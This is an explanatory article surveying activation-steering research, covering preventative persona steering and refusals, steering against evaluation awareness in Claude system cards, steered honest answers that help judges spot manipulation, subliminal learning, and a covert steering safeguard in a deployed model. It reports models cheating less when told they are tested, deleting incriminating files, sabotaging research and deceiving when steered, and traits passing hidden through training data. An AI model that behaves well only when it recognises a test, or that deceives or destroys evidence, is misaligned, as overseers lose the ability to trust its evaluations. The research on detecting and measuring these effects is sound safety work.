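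Subtracting the vector after training also substantially lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while preventative steering left the score intact. However, preventative steering still lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points on the facts that the training was meant to teach.

Chen and Arditi then used preventative steering with ordinary medical data, which doesn't make a model sycophantic or prone to making things up. The scores for both traits fell from their normal levels to about zero, with almost no change in MMLU. The result fits the formula, since *s* is close to zero and the weights learn to counteract the vector. It also suggests a risk that, if the vector contains something besides the trait, the weights will learn to counteract that too.

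### Effects on refusals

Earlier studies had found that steering aimed at other behaviours can weaken a model's refusals. Tang, Murillo and colleagues tested whether preventative steering also affects refusals in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026). They finetuned three models on data that teach either sycophancy or making things up, and added the matching persona vector at one layer during training. This table compares training without steering and training with steering at strength 3. "Attack success" is the share of harmful HarmBench requests that the model complied with. The last column is the trait score out of 100, which was between 89 and 100 without steering.

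| Training data | Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strength 3 | Trait score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making things up | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Making things up | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Making things up | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8 |
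| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4 |

The vector for the trait of making things up preserved refusals more than it prevented the trait. Most of the change in refusals had already occurred at a strength of 1.25, where the trait score was still above 96 on every model. Tang and colleagues suggest that persona vectors may be partly entangled with refusal.

The training data probably matter too. Without steering, attacks succeeded far more often after training on made-up claims than after training on sycophancy, so training on made-up claims seems to have weakened refusals by itself. If the vector includes some of that effect, adding it during training would keep the weights from learning it. The experiment didn't measure attack success in the original models, so it can't show whether steering only prevented refusals from weakening or made the models refuse more than they did before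 training.

The effects of the sycophancy vector were smaller and inconsistent. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success on HarmBench didn't change, but compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama, HarmBench results got slightly worse and XSTest results slightly better. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise. MMLU scores never varied by more than 2.1 points across the strengths tested for a given model and trait, so a developer who checked only general knowledge would have missed even the large changes in safety.

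Preventative steering suppressed the traits much less in Tang and colleagues' experiments than in Chen and Arditi's. This may be because Chen and Arditi steered every layer. It may also be because training on Chen and Arditi's facts encouraged made-up claims only as a side effect, whereas Tang and colleagues' data taught the trait directly.

### Whether good behaviour depends on recognising a test

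A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Researchers can study part of this effect by telling the model in the prompt that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this in a task that invited cheating. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%.

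It is hard to get a model to treat a test as a real situation through prompting, because a message denying that it is a test may itself seem suspicious. Developers therefore steer against the model's internal representation of being tested and check whether its behaviour gets worse.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes an early example from 2025. The main test used 100 invented scenarios in which the model had an opportunity to do something unethical, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Other tests covered sabotaging research and financial crime:

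| Test | Unsteered model said it was a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered (highest rate) | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

In the invented scenarios, all the vectors made Sonnet 4.5 mention testing less, but most produced misaligned actions in only 1–5% of cases or in none. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random sparse autoencoder features. These reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and produced no misaligned actions, so the misaligned actions under the original vectors don't seem to be something any steering of that strength would cause.

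The control does not cover every vector. The random features had the same length as the autoencoder features Anthropic had chosen for their link to testing, but some of the other vectors came from contrast pairs and varied in length. One of those made the model delete incriminating files it had refused to delete without steering. The 8–9% is also the highest rate among several vectors, each tested on only 100 prompts, so it probably slightly overstates that vector's effect.

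The reason steering made the model behave worse is also uncertain. In the deleted-files case, the steered model didn't discuss the ethics of its actions, which is unusual when a model misbehaves in such scenarios. Anthropic notes that steering may have impaired its reasoning. Alternatively, recognising a test may lead the model to consider its principles, so its good behaviour would partly depend on recognising the test, without any deliberate deception.

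Two further results suggest that the link to testing is real but limited. In longer conversations run by another model, steering against some of the vectors increased concerning behaviour clearly more than steering with random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful aims of its own. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, without steering, the features related to testing weakly predicted which answers would be misaligned. Steering had stronger effects in that version, in some cases raising the rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concluded that some, but not all, of the improvement during training came from recognising tests.

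Because vectors are hard to interpret, this experiment is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If steering has no effect on behaviour, the model may still recognise the test through another direction. As with risk-taking, words and actions may depend on separate directions, so a vector might stop a model from mentioning the test without stopping it from acting on that knowledge. Natural language autoencoders could help to check this by showing whether the activations still seem to be about a test.

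Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 and found that the model behaved slightly worse when steered. Steering increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much more likely than its predecessors to mention being tested, but that this awareness had so far shown "only modest behavioral effects".

Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine transcripts of simulated conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, and a judge model scored how far awareness of testing had shaped what the model did. In 43% of transcripts, the score indicated that awareness had influenced a specific choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little information about whether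 those choices were better or worse as a result. Steering could help answer that question if models don't learn to resist it. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* recommends preparing for steering to fail, arguing that models' awareness of tests has grown rapidly and that resistance to steering could grow just as fast.

### A more honest answer for comparison

Language models often judge other models' answers, but they can miss manipulation that involves no false statement, such as creating a sense of urgency. In *But what is your honest answer?*, Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues (2025) try to help the judge by using a steering vector to generate a more honest answer from the model being judged. The judge can then compare the two answers to see how much more honest the original could have been.

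They asked a small model, Gemma-2-2B, questions in 13 categories of manipulation. It answered each question twice, once normally and once with an instruction to manipulate the user. They then trained a single steering vector on one example, to make the honest answer *y* more probable in spite of the manipulative prompt *x*:

**loss = −log P(y | x, v)**

The model, steered with this vector, generated an alternative to every answer. The judge compared each original answer with its alternative and scored how manipulative the original was. The main analysis excluded four of the categories because their normal and manipulative answers were too similar. A second dataset tested sycophancy by having the model comment on poems, sometimes after the user said they really liked the poem.

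This table gives the probability that a judge scores a random dishonest answer as more dishonest than a random honest one, so guessing would give 0.5:

| Judge | Task | Original answer only | With steered alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Manipulation | 0.846 | 0.911 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Manipulation | 0.813 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4.1 | Sycophancy | 0.957 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Sycophancy | 0.709 | 0.848 |

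The alternative helped when the judge was capable enough to use it and had room to improve. GPT-4.1 already recognised the fairly obvious flattery about poems, and the comparison made it perform worse. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest judge, did better on the flattery but worse on the subtler manipulation.

Nearly all of the gain came from pairs of answers that the judge had ranked wrongly. On these pairs, GPT-4.1's score for manipulation rose from 0.485 to 0.815. Part of that rise would have happened anyway, because a judge tends to do better when it rescores pairs that were selected for its mistakes.

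Eshuijs and colleagues also tried using a prompt to produce the more honest alternative. With GPT-4.1 as judge, an alternative written after a request to be "objective and honest" gave a score of 0.876, compared with 0.911 for the steered one. The request was a single fixed sentence, and a better prompt might close the gap.

The researchers argue that steering doesn't have to be very reliable for this purpose, because the steered answer never reaches a user and a failed attempt leaves the original judgement intact. Their results don't fully support this. GPT-4.1's score fell from 0.846 with no alternative answer to 0.778 when the alternative was another random answer from the unsteered model, so a vector that fails to make answers more honest could make the judge worse. This seems to be uncommon, at least in these tests. The researchers trained a separate vector on an example from each of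 the nine remaining categories, and eight of the vectors improved on the judge's unaided score. The method also helped when Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, raising the score from 0.832 to 0.892.

In the nine categories, human raters found the manipulative answer more manipulative than its steered version in about 89% of cases, which supports the idea that steering made the answers more honest. However, steering also made the model more likely to mention that it was an AI, so the judge may have responded partly to disclaimers. The model was also explicitly instructed to be manipulative, and nobody knows whether a vector trained this way would reveal deception that a model had learned on its own, the case that matters most for alignment.

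### How finetuning can pass on hidden traits

Cloud and colleagues discovered an effect of finetuning called subliminal learning. A "teacher" model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists comes to prefer owls too. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student start from the same model. This worries safety researchers because filtering the training data for signs of a bad trait might not stop the trait from spreading.

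In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed that the student is mainly learning a steering vector. They computed two vectors on the same number prompts:

**v(teacher) = average activation with the trait instruction − average activation with a neutral one**

**v(student) = average activation after finetuning − average activation before it**

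If the explanation is right, the change in the student's activations should point in a similar direction to the teacher's vector. The two became steadily more aligned during training. For a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1.

Steering makes it possible to test whether the vectors cause the effect, which a prompt can't do because it offers no way of removing one direction from a finetuned model. Blank and colleagues made four changes:

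- They removed the teacher's vector while the teacher, still with its instruction, wrote the numbers. Students trained on these numbers acquired almost none of the trait.
- They gave the teacher the vector but no instruction. Its numbers still passed on the trait.
- They added the student's vector to the original model, which then showed the trait much more often without any finetuning.
- They reset the trained student's activations along its vector to their original values. This removed more than half of the trait.

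The last result shows that the vector accounts for much of what the student learned, but not all of it.

Training on numbers can pass on a preference for owls because adding a vector has several effects at once. Suppose the owl vector makes a model more likely to write "owl" and also happens to make it slightly more likely to write 347. Filtering removes mentions of owls but leaves the extra 347s. A student model trained on the numbers can match them by learning the owl vector, which also makes it favour owls. In a different model, the owl vector might make 512 more likely instead, so training on the same numbers would not pass on the preference. Consistent with this, steering Qwen2.5-7B with its own vectors made it better at predicting its own trait-influenced numbers, while steering OLMo-3-7B with OLMo's vectors made it worse at predicting Qwen's.

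The account also predicts which traits will spread. Students mostly learned to prefer the same animals that Qwen could be steered to prefer, with a correlation of 0.75 across 16 animals. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer those animals either. Peacocks seemed to be an exception, since steering worked well but the student didn't learn the preference in two passes through the data. It did learn the preference when trained for ten passes.

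Students also learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, although the vectors produced no recognisable trait. Blank and colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation.

Subliminal learning depends on how the student is trained. It appeared with LoRA but not when the researchers trained all the weights. It also required an optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts the size of each weight's updates separately. With plain gradient descent, a small fraction of the weights had gradients large enough to drown out the weak signal along the teacher's vector. Freezing those weights restored the effect. The effect was much weaker in Gemma-3-4B than in Qwen, so the danger probably also varies between models.

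*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) treats the student's task as a noisy inverse problem, which means working backwards from imperfect data to the vector that produced them. Such problems are hard when the output responds much more to some directions than to others. If moving 1 unit along direction A changes the output as much as moving 100 units along direction B, an error of a whole unit along B changes the output only as much as an error of 0.01 units along A. A large error along B therefore barely affects the data, and correcting it takes many examples. Adjusting for these differences in sensitivity substantially improved the direction the student recovered.

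People who use steered models to write training data, as Deshpande and colleagues did for their detector, may therefore pass on more than they intend. If the model they train started as a copy of the steered one, it may learn the vector along with the intended lesson. Vectors can also reproduce harmful effects of finetuning. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that vectors taken from models finetuned on a narrow harmful task can make the original model misbehave on many unrelated tasks.

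### Steering in deployed models

Developers have rarely reported steering the models they offer to the public. In 2024, Anthropic ran a brief demonstration in which Claude kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. A group at Google preferred steered versions of Gemini 1.5 for its own purposes until an update made prompting work better.

The clearest report of steering as a safeguard is in the first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced that in a narrow set of cases it would, without telling users, alter their requests and steer the model to avoid helping with frontier AI development. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the card, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, this was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

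Steering suits this purpose unusually well because its main drawback is that it damages a model's abilities, and here the aim was to make the model less capable at certain tasks. Users also can't remove a vector by rewording their requests. But they would have been unable to tell that their answers were deliberately worse, and the announcement provoked a strong backlash. Anthropic had changed the safeguards by 11 June. Requests that trigger them now go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user can see the switch.
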